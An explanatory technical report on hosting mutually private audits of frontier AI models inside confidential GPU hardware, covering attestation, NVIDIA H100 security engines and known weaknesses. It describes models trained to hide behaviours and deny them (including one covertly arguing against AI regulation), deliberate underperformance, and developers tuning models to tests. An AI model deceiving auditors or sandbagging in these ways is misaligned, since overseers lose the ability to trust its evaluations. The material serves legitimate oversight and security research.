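# Confidential GPU computing as a host for audits of frontier AI models

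## What an audit inside sealed hardware requires

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features in recent server processors and NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs that let software run in a sealed state, in which the machine's operator can start and stop the software but cannot read the data it is working on. Cloud companies sell it mainly to customers who don't want to trust a cloud provider with their data. Since 2024, a few groups have also tried using it to let an outside body test an AI company's model without the company having to reveal the model or the outside body having to reveal its tests.

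*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) addresses a deadlock between the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the evaluator, the outside body that audits it. The developer owns the model's weights, the billions or trillions of numbers set by training, and a thief with a copy of them needs little else to run the model. The evaluator owns the tests. If the evaluator sends them through the developer's API, the interface customers use to query the model, the developer can read and store every question. If the evaluator asks for the weights so that it can run the tests on its own machines, the developer will usually refuse. Trask, Messing and colleagues, most of them at Google or at OpenMined, a maker of privacy software, know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to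 protect a benchmark.

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses the case to illustrate accidental exposure. The study, which the British defence institute RUSI published with Google's support, identifies seven security risks in outside access, including accidental exposure and model theft.

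Evaluators' reasons for secrecy get less attention than developers' do. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives several. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability they are meant to measure. Tests of cyberattack skills can contain dangerous material. A developer that knows the method can also tune the model to it, much as Volkswagen wrote software that recognised the official emissions test from the car's speed and steering wheel position. An AI developer would not need detection software, since it controls the system and usually knows when a test is taking place. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to log nothing, but the evaluator cannot check that they keep it. For this reason, the maintainers of the ARC-AGI benchmark ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private"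 set of questions and held back the fully private one.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict in set notation. Let P_M be what the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M what the owner requires from the evaluator, with P_E and R_E as the corresponding sets for the evaluator. A privacy problem exists when P_M ∩ R_E or P_E ∩ R_M is nonempty, meaning that one side needs something the other wants to hide. The problem is mutual when both intersections are nonempty. The owner has no direct need to read the evaluator's questions, but P_E ∩ R_M can still be nonempty because the owner wants assurance that the evaluator stays within agreed bounds, and the easy way to get it is to watch the evaluator work.

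Letting the developer watch could help an audit find more. Anthropic staff wrote in 2023, after an outside audit of one of their models, that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known the method. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could instead give the evaluator more access and information, although the evaluator would still have to rediscover some things. That seems right for an audit meant to convince outsiders, but it assumes that the developer can safely give more access.

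### Four parties

An audit inside a sealed machine involves two parties besides the developer and the evaluator. The host operator runs the physical computer. The chip maker (Intel or AMD for the processor, NVIDIA for the GPU) designs the hardware and certifies the keys inside it.

| Party | What it wants to protect | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, architecture, the code that runs the model, versions without safeguards | Evaluator, and the host operator where that is another company |
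| Evaluator | Test questions, methods, scoring rules, the integrity of the result | Developer and host operator |
| Host operator | Its own systems and its other customers | Software in the sealed environment, which it cannot inspect |
| Chip maker | Certification keys and closed firmware | Everyone else |

A developer with a cloud business can also be the host operator, as Google was in its 2026 pilot. The evaluator's tests then run on a machine owned by the company that must not see them.

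### Memory, hashes and signatures

Inference means running a trained model on an input to get an output. The GPU combines the input with the weights layer by layer, and the intermediate numbers each layer produces are called activations. On an ordinary machine, weights and activations are stored unencrypted in GPU memory, the fast memory mounted next to the GPU's processor. Encrypting data on disk or on the network doesn't protect it during inference, because the GPU has to compute on the unencrypted numbers.

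Cloud machines often run software for several customers at once. A control program called the hypervisor divides the physical computer into virtual machines, each of which acts as a separate computer for the software inside it. The hypervisor belongs to the host operator and can ordinarily read the memory of every virtual machine under it. Encryption in use is meant to prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so the hypervisor can read only scrambled data. Intel sells this technology as TDX and AMD sells it as SEV-SNP. A virtual machine protected this way is called a confidential virtual machine. Together with GPUs in a matching confidential mode, it forms an enclave, the sealed environment in which the audit runs. The technical literature calls an enclave a trusted execution environment, or TEE.

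People outside the enclave can check what is in it using hashes and digital signatures. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. If one bit of the file changes, the string changes, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string. With a digital signature, the holder of a private key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and that nobody has altered it since. In an enclave, the private key belongs to the chip, which derives it from secret numbers that the chip maker burned in at the factory. The hardware records a hash of each piece of software as it loads, called a measurement, and signs the collection. Before uploading anything, the developer and evaluator can each compare this signed report, called an attestation, with what they agreed to.

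### Black-box and white-box access

An audit inside an enclave also requires a decision about what the evaluator may do with the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe three levels of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends inputs and reads outputs, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. The evaluator might, for example, ask a version of the model without refusal training for help with a cyberattack, to find the upper limit of its ability. Grey-box access provides more information, including the probabilities that the model assigns to each piece of its output. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect the model's internal computations, including activations and gradients (which measure how a result would shift if the inputs or weights changed slightly), and train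 the model further towards a goal of the evaluator's choice. With this access, the evaluator might train a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to look for signs that the model is underperforming on purpose.

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these depths with the amount of information and time the evaluator gets. At AL3 the evaluator has white-box access, full internal reports and more than 20 business days. They wrote in January 2026 that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. But Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive the weights for work such as probing activations. They add that such access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees, so the two accounts may differ over who counts as outside.

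They also differ over what AL3 contains. Hurel and colleagues borrow the three levels but include the weights and training data themselves in AL3, whereas Charnock and colleagues' access table for that level lists activations and gradients but no copy of the weights. The difference matters for an enclave, which could offer something close to what Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, call "de facto white-box" access, where the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. Enough activations and gradients would help an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, so the raw readings would have to stay inside the enclave too.

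### Fixed benchmarks and open-ended investigations

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. Both sides can agree on the code before the run, and the result can be as small as one number.

An investigating agent is an AI system that chooses its own tests of the model under audit (the subject model) and follows up on what it finds. In a demonstration from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent examined a model's internals, guessed that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then wrote conversations to check. The UK AI Security Institute has already used one such agent, a pre-release version of Petri, to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri, which Anthropic later published as open source, probes a model through long invented scenarios.

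Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, measured which tools help an agent of this kind. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it when asked. With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones that used a second model to generate many varied prompts, and they raised the rate above 50%. White-box tools gave mixed results but sometimes helped the agent find a behaviour it had missed in conversation. One model covertly argued against AI regulation, and in one of its training variants the agent never detected this through conversation alone. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, then showed unusual activity under "AI governance and oversight" across 50 generic prompts, so the agent knew which topic to investigate.

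On this evidence, an enclave with only a chat connection between the two models would support much of what these agents do well. But the evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted in fairly small open models, and a frontier model's own faults may be harder to draw out through chat.

Agents also produce erratic results. Anthropic's investigator solved a test case with a hidden goal in 13% of single attempts, and in 42% when additional software pooled the findings of many parallel runs. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that giving Petri's agent a codebase to consult could sometimes reduce how much bad behaviour it drew out. One run is therefore weak evidence, and an evaluator needs a record of exactly what material the agent had.

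The developer's larger difficulty is that it cannot review tests that do not exist yet. It can approve the agent, the tools and the rules on what may leave the machine, but it must accept whatever tests the agent then writes.

### Leaks from the inside

An enclave keeps outsiders from looking in, but it does not by itself stop the software inside from sending information out. Trask and colleagues point out that unknown code in an enclave could copy all of a user's data to the outside, and that a remote-login service left switched on would let an administrator change the software after the attestation was sent. A hash only identifies a program, so someone still has to read the code to find out whether it can be trusted.

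Both sides of an audit bring code they would rather not show, because the developer's inference code contains trade secrets and the evaluator's analysis code reveals its method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code if a check confirms that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can reach the network. A single check suits a benchmark, where the code is finished before the run, but an agent that writes code as it goes would need the same check at every step.

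Permitted output can also leak secrets. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, concedes that a user allowed to query the model could still extract it through prompts. Capping the size of the output helps, but it protects the developer's weights better than the evaluator's questions. A trillion weights at one byte each fill a terabyte, ten million times the size of a 100-kilobyte report, so they cannot leave in the report. But the report could still reveal the width of the model's layers, a single number that developers also guard. It could also hold a hundred of the evaluator's best questions, exposing them if the developer gets to read it.

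### The requirements

Hardware that is to host an investigation of this kind has to meet six requirements.

1. Capacity for two models. An agent outside the enclave would carry the subject model's answers out with every exchange, so both models belong inside. A terabyte of weights takes up more than twelve GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, the size in Google's pilot, before the agent has any room. The agent may also be somebody's secret: in the full paper, *AuditBench* (2026), it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, whose weights Anthropic does not publish.

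2. Tolerable speed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. Against a fixed deadline, an enclave at half speed allows half as many runs, and the jump from 13% to 42% suggests that this would cost findings.

3. Proof of what runs. The proof has to cover the software, the GPU settings and the subject model. A developer could submit a better-behaved version than the one it sells, as Bucknall and colleagues warn. Matching hashes show that two files are the same, but the evaluator also needs a trustworthy hash of the version on sale.

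4. Secrecy in both directions. The weights must stay hidden from the evaluator and the tests from the developer, with the host operator shut out of both. The protection has to hold for data moving between chips as well as for data at rest in memory.

5. Controlled output. The parties must settle in advance what may leave, in what form and to whom, and software that both have inspected must enforce it. These rules, the egress control, have to bind the developer's inference code as tightly as they bind the agent.

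6. Trust assumptions that the parties can accept. In the account of Trask and colleagues, an enclave's guarantees hold unless the host operator and the chip maker collude. With an independent cloud company as host, an evaluator may find that easy to accept. If the developer runs the machine itself, one of the two possible colluders is the party with most to gain from seeing the tests, and the evaluator depends on the chip maker alone.

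## How an NVIDIA GPU keeps a model from the machine's operator

A developer may store its model, encrypted, on a disk in someone else's server. To run the model, the server has to load the weights into main memory, send them across PCIe (the standard connection between a processor and its add-on cards) and place them unencrypted in GPU memory. On an ordinary server, the host operator could read them along the way. NVIDIA built confidential mode to prevent this, first in the H100, a data-centre GPU of its Hopper generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute* page dates early access to July 2023 and general access to April 2024.

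NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret. Its own overview is a white paper for early users, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023). A team from IBM Research and Ohio State University examined the design more closely, from outside the company, for *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025). They added logging to the open-source parts of NVIDIA's drivers, recorded what the drivers exchanged with an H100, and used NVIDIA's patents to fill in what they could not observe. The peer-reviewed version, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), keeps most of the findings, with harsher judgments on a few.

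### From the disk to the processor

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains how to store weights on an untrusted disk and decrypt them only inside an enclave. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, then encrypts the data key with another key held in a key management service, which uses its keys on request without releasing them. When the enclave starts, it sends the service an attestation containing a new public key. If the service accepts the attestation, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it with that public key and sends it back. The host operator can relay these messages but cannot read the data key.

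The security of the weights depends partly on who runs the key service. Running it in the developer's account at the cloud company is convenient, but anyone who takes over the account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights outside the enclave. The cloud company also has technical access. Running the service on the developer's own machine avoids both problems, but the developer has to build it securely. The service could also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret the top two of RAND's five security levels for model weights, which are meant for theft attempts by states, as requiring the service to run inside the enclave. For most audits, the developer's own machine seems good enough, since the developer already has the weights and reveals nothing by holding their key.

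The software in the confidential virtual machine now decrypts the block of weights into its private memory. The processor's memory controller re-encrypts the weights as it writes them to the memory chips, using a temporary key unique to this virtual machine.

The H100 needs a confidential virtual machine running on the processor, and the weights exist there in readable form before they reach the GPU. The virtual machine also has full authority to configure the GPU, so, as Gu and colleagues point out, an attacker who breaks into it also gets past the GPU's defences. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design that could in principle avoid exposing the weights to the processor. The accelerator fetches the data key and decrypts the weights itself, while the processor only passes on encrypted data.

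### Starting the GPU in a known state

The host operator owns the GPU and could have loaded altered firmware onto it before the audit. The GPU therefore checks its own firmware every time it starts, in a chain where each part verifies the next. Four small specialised units inside the GPU, called engines, perform most of its security functions.

| Engine | Work in confidential mode | Basis for the description |
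|---|---|---|
| Foundation Security Processor (FSP) | Checks the signature on the GSP's first code and starts it | Open driver code and statements by NVIDIA staff |
| GPU System Processor (GSP) | Manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver | Open driver code and logged exchanges |
| Secure Processor (SEC2) | Creates the protected memory region, switches on confidential mode, signs the GPU's attestation | Mostly patents |
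| SEC2, continued | Checks signed commands and wipes freed memory | Open driver code and logged calls |
| Copy engines | Move data into and out of protected memory, decrypting or encrypting it on the way | Open driver code, checked against patents |

The FSP starts first. Its read-only boot code checks its firmware, and on some boards an external security controller checks it too. The NVIDIA driver inside the confidential virtual machine then sends the FSP the address of the first code the GSP will run, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. The FSP copies the code, verifies the signature and lets the code run. That code loads and verifies the GSP's main firmware. According to an NVIDIA engineer on the company's developer forum, the GSP then starts SEC2. Gu and colleagues could not observe this step because it happens inside the chip.

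NVIDIA's accounts differ on which engine in the GPU turns on confidential mode and produces the attestation. The company's engineers said in a conference talk that the FSP does both, while the patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues think the difference doesn't affect security, because users have to trust both engines anyway. That is a fair point about the security guarantee, but the discrepancy shows how little an outsider can verify about the inside of the chip.

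A valid signature shows that NVIDIA issued the firmware. An old version with a known flaw also has a valid signature, which is one reason the parties need the GPU's signed report of what it is running.

### Agreeing on keys

This design treats the PCIe link as untrusted, so the driver and the GPU need encryption keys that the host operator doesn't have. They establish these keys using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. Nertney describes its core as a Diffie-Hellman exchange. In the textbook form, both sides know a public number g and a large prime p. The driver picks a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the GPU picks a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each side raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, and both get gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper who sees both messages has no practical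 way to compute that value.

An attacker between the driver and the GPU could still run a separate key exchange with each and decrypt everything they send each other. The GPU's certified identity is meant to prevent this.

The two sides derive all the session keys from the shared secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys on an H100: six for the GSP, six for SEC2 and 32 for the copy engines. Each of the eight logical copy engines has four keys, because application and driver traffic use separate keys in each direction.

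### Through the staging buffer

The GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in main memory that the virtual machine leaves unprotected. The host operator can read and change this buffer, so each must encrypt confidential data before writing it there.

NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, a standard method that both hides data and detects changes to it. For each message, the sender combines the key K with a 96-bit number called the initialisation vector, or IV, to generate a stream of random-looking bits S(K, IV). It then combines this stream with the plaintext P:

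C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)

The operation ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. The sender also computes a short authentication tag from the key, the IV and the ciphertext C. The receiver recomputes the tag. If anyone has changed the message on the way, the tags differ and decryption fails.

Two messages must never use the same IV under the same key. If they did, XORing the ciphertexts would cancel the keystream, giving C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂, and an eavesdropper would learn exactly where the two plaintexts differ. NVIDIA's software increases the IV with each message and replaces the key before the IVs run out. Sender and receiver each keep a count, which also prevents replays. If the host operator records a valid message and resends it, the receiver checks it against a later IV and the tag no longer matches.

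In NVIDIA's account, the driver encrypts the block of weights inside the virtual machine and puts the ciphertext in the staging buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, checks its authentication tag, decrypts it and writes the weights into the compute protected region, the part of GPU memory that confidential mode blocks from outside access. The copy engine encrypts results before they leave the GPU and return by the same route.

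Gu and colleagues could confirm only some of this, because a model's weights are moved by CUDA, NVIDIA's closed-source library for running programs on the GPU. They replaced the encryption library that CUDA calls with their own and saw CUDA obtain and use the keys belonging to the copy engines and SEC2. They could not follow how CUDA protects each kind of data, and they label their account of that as speculation. Their 2026 summary of six data paths marks CUDA's as unknown for both secrecy and integrity. This path matters most to a developer but has the least independent evidence, and for much of it the developer relies on Nertney's statement that the buffer will contain only encrypted data. A developer could at least test for gross failures by loading a file with known contents and searching the staging buffer for them from the host.

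### Plaintext in GPU memory

The block is stored as plaintext in the protected region, because Hopper GPUs do not encrypt their memory. The hardware protects the region through access control, blocking requests from outside. The protected region can take up most of the memory, about 90% in an example from Gu and colleagues. The rest stays open for exchanging data that is already encrypted.

The hardware also limits what can leave the GPU's protected memory region. Once one of the GPU's computing units has accessed that region, any access it attempts to memory outside causes a fault. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt it. This prevents a faulty or hostile GPU program from writing weights into unprotected memory. However, software in the virtual machine can still retrieve the weights through the encrypted channel and send them wherever the egress control permits.

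A host normally controls a GPU through registers, which are small storage cells that hold settings and status information, and through a window into GPU memory. In confidential mode, a firewall hides most registers and blocks the host from using the window to reach the protected region of memory. Gu and colleagues tested how much stays visible by reading the H100's entire 16-megabyte register space from the host, four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value and 80.25% returned an error. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, 1,042 (about 0.02%) returned a non-zero value, and the rest returned errors.

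Those 1,042 locations might be harmless. NVIDIA says it leaves some registers open so that the host can manage the card, but it publishes no description of them, and Gu and colleagues have asked for one. Their program only read the registers, so it doesn't show which ones the host can write to. Those would matter more to an attacker trying to change the GPU's behaviour.

Another way into a GPU is through the server's management chip, which lets technicians control the machine remotely even when its main processor is off. According to Nertney, the H100 limits this route to anonymous information about the card's health. It also disables JTAG, a standard hardware debugging port, and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Programmers need those counters to speed up their code, so NVIDIA offers a development mode that encrypts the traffic but leaves the counters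 available. An audit should not run in that mode, and both parties can check the setting beforehand.

### Wiping the memory

When the audit ends, the host operator may give the GPU to another customer. The weights would still be in its memory, unencrypted, so the GPU has to erase them first. Switching confidential mode on or off takes effect only when the GPU resets. During the reset, Nertney writes, a lock blocks access to GPU memory until the firmware has wiped the memory and the registers. The reset also removes the session keys. The lock also stops a host operator from resetting the GPU in the middle of an audit to read the data left in memory.

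The driver also erases memory during normal operation. When it frees memory, it sends SEC2 a list of erase commands, and SEC2 checks the signature on each command before carrying it out. The driver splits large areas into smaller pieces and signs the command for each one.

### Which attackers the design covers

NVIDIA's design assumes a powerful host operator. In the threat model Gu and colleagues describe, the attacker may control the server's boot firmware, operating system and hypervisor. The attacker may also read main memory, record and alter PCIe traffic, install different firmware on the GPU, move the GPU between virtual machines, or remove the card. Nertney also includes basic physical attacks, such as fitting a device between the processor and the GPU to record traffic. These threats include most of what a cloud company's staff could do with ordinary equipment. They also apply when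 a developer hosts the audit itself and wants to see the evaluator's tests.

The design does not protect against denial of service, meaning attacks that stop the work without exposing it. Encryption cannot prevent a machine's owner from switching it off, and the most the hardware can do is destroy the keys when that happens. An interruption is a nuisance for a cloud customer, but it could affect the findings of an audit, because a developer that runs the machine could cut off an audit it dislikes and blame a fault. The evaluator would know that the run had stopped but could not use the hardware to force it to finish. The parties would have to agree in advance on what happens after an interruption, for instance that the evaluator may repeat the run elsewhere and publish that the first was cut short.

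Opening the chip package is out of scope too. The H100's memory sits in the same package as the processor, linked to it by very fine wiring under protective layers. To read the data passing between them, an attacker would have to remove those layers and probe the wires while the chip was running. Gu and colleagues describe this as technically hard and likely to destroy the chip, and they give it as the reason NVIDIA could leave the memory unencrypted. A cloud technician is unlikely to try it, but a few ruined GPUs would be a small cost to a state that wanted a frontier model's weights. The exclusion therefore deserves more attention in an audit of a frontier model than in an ordinary business deployment.

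### What Gu and colleagues found

Gu and colleagues ran their tests on a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, passing a single GPU to the confidential virtual machine. They did not report recovering any weights or user data from the host's side. They found that confidential mode leaves some control information exposed, and they disclosed all their findings to NVIDIA before publishing.

The clearest leak is in the channel that the driver uses to send commands to the GSP. The commands are encrypted, but their headers and the queue positions are not. To find these unencrypted fields, an attacker must first locate a table of addresses in the virtual machine's memory. The table's first entry is its own address, so a program can search memory one 4,096-byte page at a time for a page that begins with its own address. Gu and colleagues dumped the memory from the hypervisor and showed the readable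 fields, which let an attacker follow when the driver sends commands and sometimes guess their type. They also argue from the data layout that an attacker could change the queue positions to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands, but they report no such attack.

The researchers also timed all 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GSP over the life of one virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took visibly longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size from its duration. But this channel carries the driver's management data, and the model's weights go through the copy engines. The host can also read a counter that changes whenever the GPU records a memory fault, which is another small leak. The researchers rate this risk as low because faults are rare.

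SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, so the signals it sends back to the driver are unprotected. The host operator could forge a signal that an erase job has finished. Gu and colleagues did not test how the driver would respond. At worst, it seems the driver would reuse memory that still contains old data, but only within the same virtual machine, because the lock at reset is a separate mechanism.

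An attacker could also alter the queue that feeds SEC2 its commands and point SEC2 at a different batch, but SEC2 would reject any batch without a valid signature. In 2025 the researchers classed this weakness as denial of service and therefore out of scope. In 2026 they reclassified it as a partial loss of integrity. They reported no new attack, but the stricter label seems right because they had not tested whether SEC2 would accept a genuine signed batch at the wrong time.

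In each of these cases, NVIDIA adapted older software to a new purpose and did not encrypt everything. Gu and colleagues recommend also encrypting the headers and queue positions, and making the timing of transfers uniform.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, also has a confidential mode. The 2026 version of Gu and colleagues' paper describes what NVIDIA had announced about this mode and what NVIDIA's drivers supported by then, but they did not test a Blackwell GPU.

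| Feature | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Data in GPU memory | Plaintext, protected by access control | No encryption described |
| Traffic between processor and GPU | Encrypted, through staging buffers | The same, as of driver version 590 |
| Direct GPU access to the virtual machine's private memory | No | Expected, not supported in driver 590 |
| Traffic between GPUs over NVLink | Unencrypted in the multi-GPU mode | Encryption expected |
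| What starts the GSP | FSP | FSP or SEC2, judging by the driver code |

A developer should be most careful with the entry on GPU memory, because a GPU can be said to protect data "in memory" whether it uses access control or encryption. Gu and colleagues describe Hopper's memory as unencrypted and do not settle whether Blackwell's is encrypted. NVIDIA left Hopper's memory unencrypted because the package is difficult to open, and that reason would also apply to Blackwell, whose memory is inside the package too. Unless NVIDIA promises encryption in a specification, a developer should assume that Blackwell's memory also holds the weights in plaintext.

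Giving the GPU direct access to private memory, which the industry calls trusted I/O, would remove the staging buffer. The GPU proves its identity, the virtual machine admits it to the trusted computing base, and the hardware encrypts the PCIe link, so software no longer has to decide which data to protect. That should help with leaks like the exposed headers, which exist because someone has to find and encrypt each data structure separately. Intel and AMD have each designed the processor side of trusted I/O, under the names TDX Connect and SEV-TIO. Linux 6.19, released in February 2026, added initial support for link encryption and device authentication, and Linux developers planned the rest for later versions.

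Gu and colleagues do not cover Rubin, Blackwell's successor, so their work cannot support an entry for it in the table. An evaluator offered a Rubin machine cannot assume that the strengths or weaknesses found in the H100 carry over.

### Accelerators without a confidential mode

Many AI chips have no confidential mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a way to use them anyway, which they call bridging. It makes the chip an extension of an enclave on the CPU and relies on that enclave to control access to the chip.

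The processor or the hypervisor can allow only the enclave's processor cores to run code that touches the accelerator. It can also set up one-way memory, where the enclave writes inputs into an area that only the accelerator can read, and the accelerator writes outputs into an area that only the enclave can read. A simpler version treats the whole virtual machine as the enclave, so any accelerator attached to it is inside the boundary. The operating system and every service in the virtual machine are also inside the boundary, so a flaw in any of them could expose the model.

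Pattern Labs and Anthropic call bridging "not airtight", because the data travels unencrypted from the processor to the accelerator. Someone with a recording device on the PCIe connection could copy the weights as they load. The accelerator also needs its own memory isolation, and someone has to check that its debugging features are off. Bridging could be acceptable where the developer trusts the cloud company not to tamper with its hardware and mainly fears intruders or careless staff. Amazon, for example, says it designed its Nitro System so that its own operators cannot access customers' data, and an outside security firm has reviewed the claim. Bridging suits an evaluator much less when the developer owns the machine, since the developer could attach the recording device.

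The guide does not address everything an audit needs, since it covers inference by a single accelerator and excludes interpretability research and the links between accelerators. It also assumes that the program inside the enclave holds no secrets, so the model owner, cloud company and user can all inspect its source code. The weights and the description of the model's architecture arrive later as encrypted data. The parties would then not need the blacked-out code that Trask and colleagues propose, but only if a generic program can run the model well. A developer that has spent years on its own inference code may not want to replace it with code that everyone can read.

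## How the parties check the machine before releasing their secrets

The weights and the tests reach the enclave encrypted, and each party holds back its key until the machine passes a series of checks. The checks start with secret numbers inside the chips and end with a key sent over the network. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes how CENSUS, an Athens security firm, worked through most of them on Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and H100 GPUs. Google had not yet opened these machines to all customers, so it may since have fixed some of the faults CENSUS encountered.

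### From fused keys to a signed quote

Intel fuses two secret keys into each processor at the factory. It keeps a copy of one, the root provisioning key, and uses it later to recognise the chip. According to CENSUS, Intel keeps no copy of the other, the root seal key.

When a confidential virtual machine starts, each stage hashes the next one before running it, a procedure called measured boot. Intel's TDX puts the hash of its own control module in a field called MRSEAM and the hash of the virtual machine's first firmware in MRTD. Hashes of whatever loads afterwards, such as the operating system's kernel, go into four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3. Software cannot overwrite these registers but can only extend them:

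R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(x))

Here x is the new component, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a tampered kernel still changes it even if the kernel loads something harmless afterwards.

The virtual machine then requests a report of all these values. A small Intel program, running in its own protected memory outside the virtual machine, signs the report with an attestation key derived from the root seal key. The signed report is called a quote. Intel certifies the attestation key through a certificate for that processor, so a verifier can follow the signatures up to Intel's root certificate. The verifier has to trust Intel not to sign a false quote, which CENSUS says Intel technically could do. On AMD machines, a security coprocessor signs the report.

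A quote also has a 64-byte field, the report data, which software in the virtual machine fills in. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number used only once, and looks for it in this field. *SinClave* (2023), a paper on how attackers can abuse genuine enclaves, explains that the nonce shows that the evidence is fresh.

The verifier still has to check the certificates, Intel's lists of revoked certificates, the processor's patch level and every measurement. It can send the quote to Intel's Trust Authority, a cloud service that returns a signed verdict, or it can avoid depending on that service by running the checks locally with the interfaces and files that Intel publishes. CENSUS tried both methods. It found an apparently unintentional bug in Intel's service and warns clients to compare the verdict with the original quote.

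### The GPU's report

The parties have to verify the GPU separately. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs. Each time the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key pair and signs the public key with an identity key built into the device. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report containing the nonce and the GPU's measurements. The verifier checks the certificate chain, uses an NVIDIA online service to check whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, and verifies the signature on the report.

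The report identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's lists of correct hashes for those versions, called Reference Integrity Manifests, and compares each hash with the corresponding one in the report. If they all match, the GPU is running firmware that NVIDIA released. The parties should also agree on the oldest versions they will accept.

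NVIDIA also offers to do this work through its Remote Attestation Service, which CENSUS used. The service takes the GPU's measurements and returns a signed token with claims about the GPU's state.

| Check | Where it happens |
|---|---|
| Signature and certificates on the processor's quote | Locally, with files from Intel |
| Revocation and patch level of the processor | Locally, with lists from Intel that need regular updates |
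| Nonce and signature on the GPU's report | Locally |
| Revocation of the GPU's certificates | NVIDIA's online status service |
| Correct hashes for the GPU's firmware | Download from NVIDIA, then local comparison |
| Overall verdict on the GPU | Locally, or from NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service |

Schambach and colleagues stored Intel's files on the test machine in advance. Neither they nor CENSUS report doing the same with NVIDIA's files. A saved list of correct hashes should stay usable for as long as the parties accept that firmware version. A saved answer about revocation is less useful, because NVIDIA could revoke the certificate the day after the answer is saved. An audit cut off from the internet would need a rule about how old that answer may be.

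The checks take little time. Schambach and colleagues ran the processor and GPU attestation 100 times, and each run took 1.16 seconds on average. They kept the verifier on the same machine to exclude network delay.

### Two parties check one enclave

Suppose that a developer and an evaluator have agreed on the software for an audit, packed it into one image and written down the measurements it should produce. A cloud company starts the image. The enclave generates a key pair and a certificate for the public key. The evaluator sends the nonce n_E, the developer sends n_D, and each receives a quote with its own report data:

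Evaluator's quote: n_E ‖ H(certificate)

Developer's quote: n_D ‖ H(certificate)

Each part is 32 bytes, so the two fill the field exactly. Each party checks its quote, connects to the server that holds this certificate and verifies the GPU. The parties then compare certificate hashes, for example by telephone. If the hashes agree, both have checked the same enclave. Without this comparison, the host operator could start the image twice and connect each party to a different copy, and the tests would never run on the model.

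The evaluator also has to know which model it is testing. The weights load after launch, so the launch measurements don't cover them. The image can contain the weights' expected hash and reject any file that doesn't match.

The developer's key service now releases the key to the weights, and the evaluator's releases the key to the tests. CENSUS compares this arrangement with one where the virtual machine makes its own disk key and seals it with a virtual security chip. The sealed key works without a network, but nobody outside can revoke it. Outside key services seem better for an audit, because either party can then prevent an unapproved second run by withholding its key. Each service should also release its key only once per run. *SinClave* describes an attack in which the adversary obtains a user's secrets through an enclave that the user trusts. Schambach and colleagues guard against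 extra copies by giving each virtual machine its own policy and marking it as attested once it has passed.

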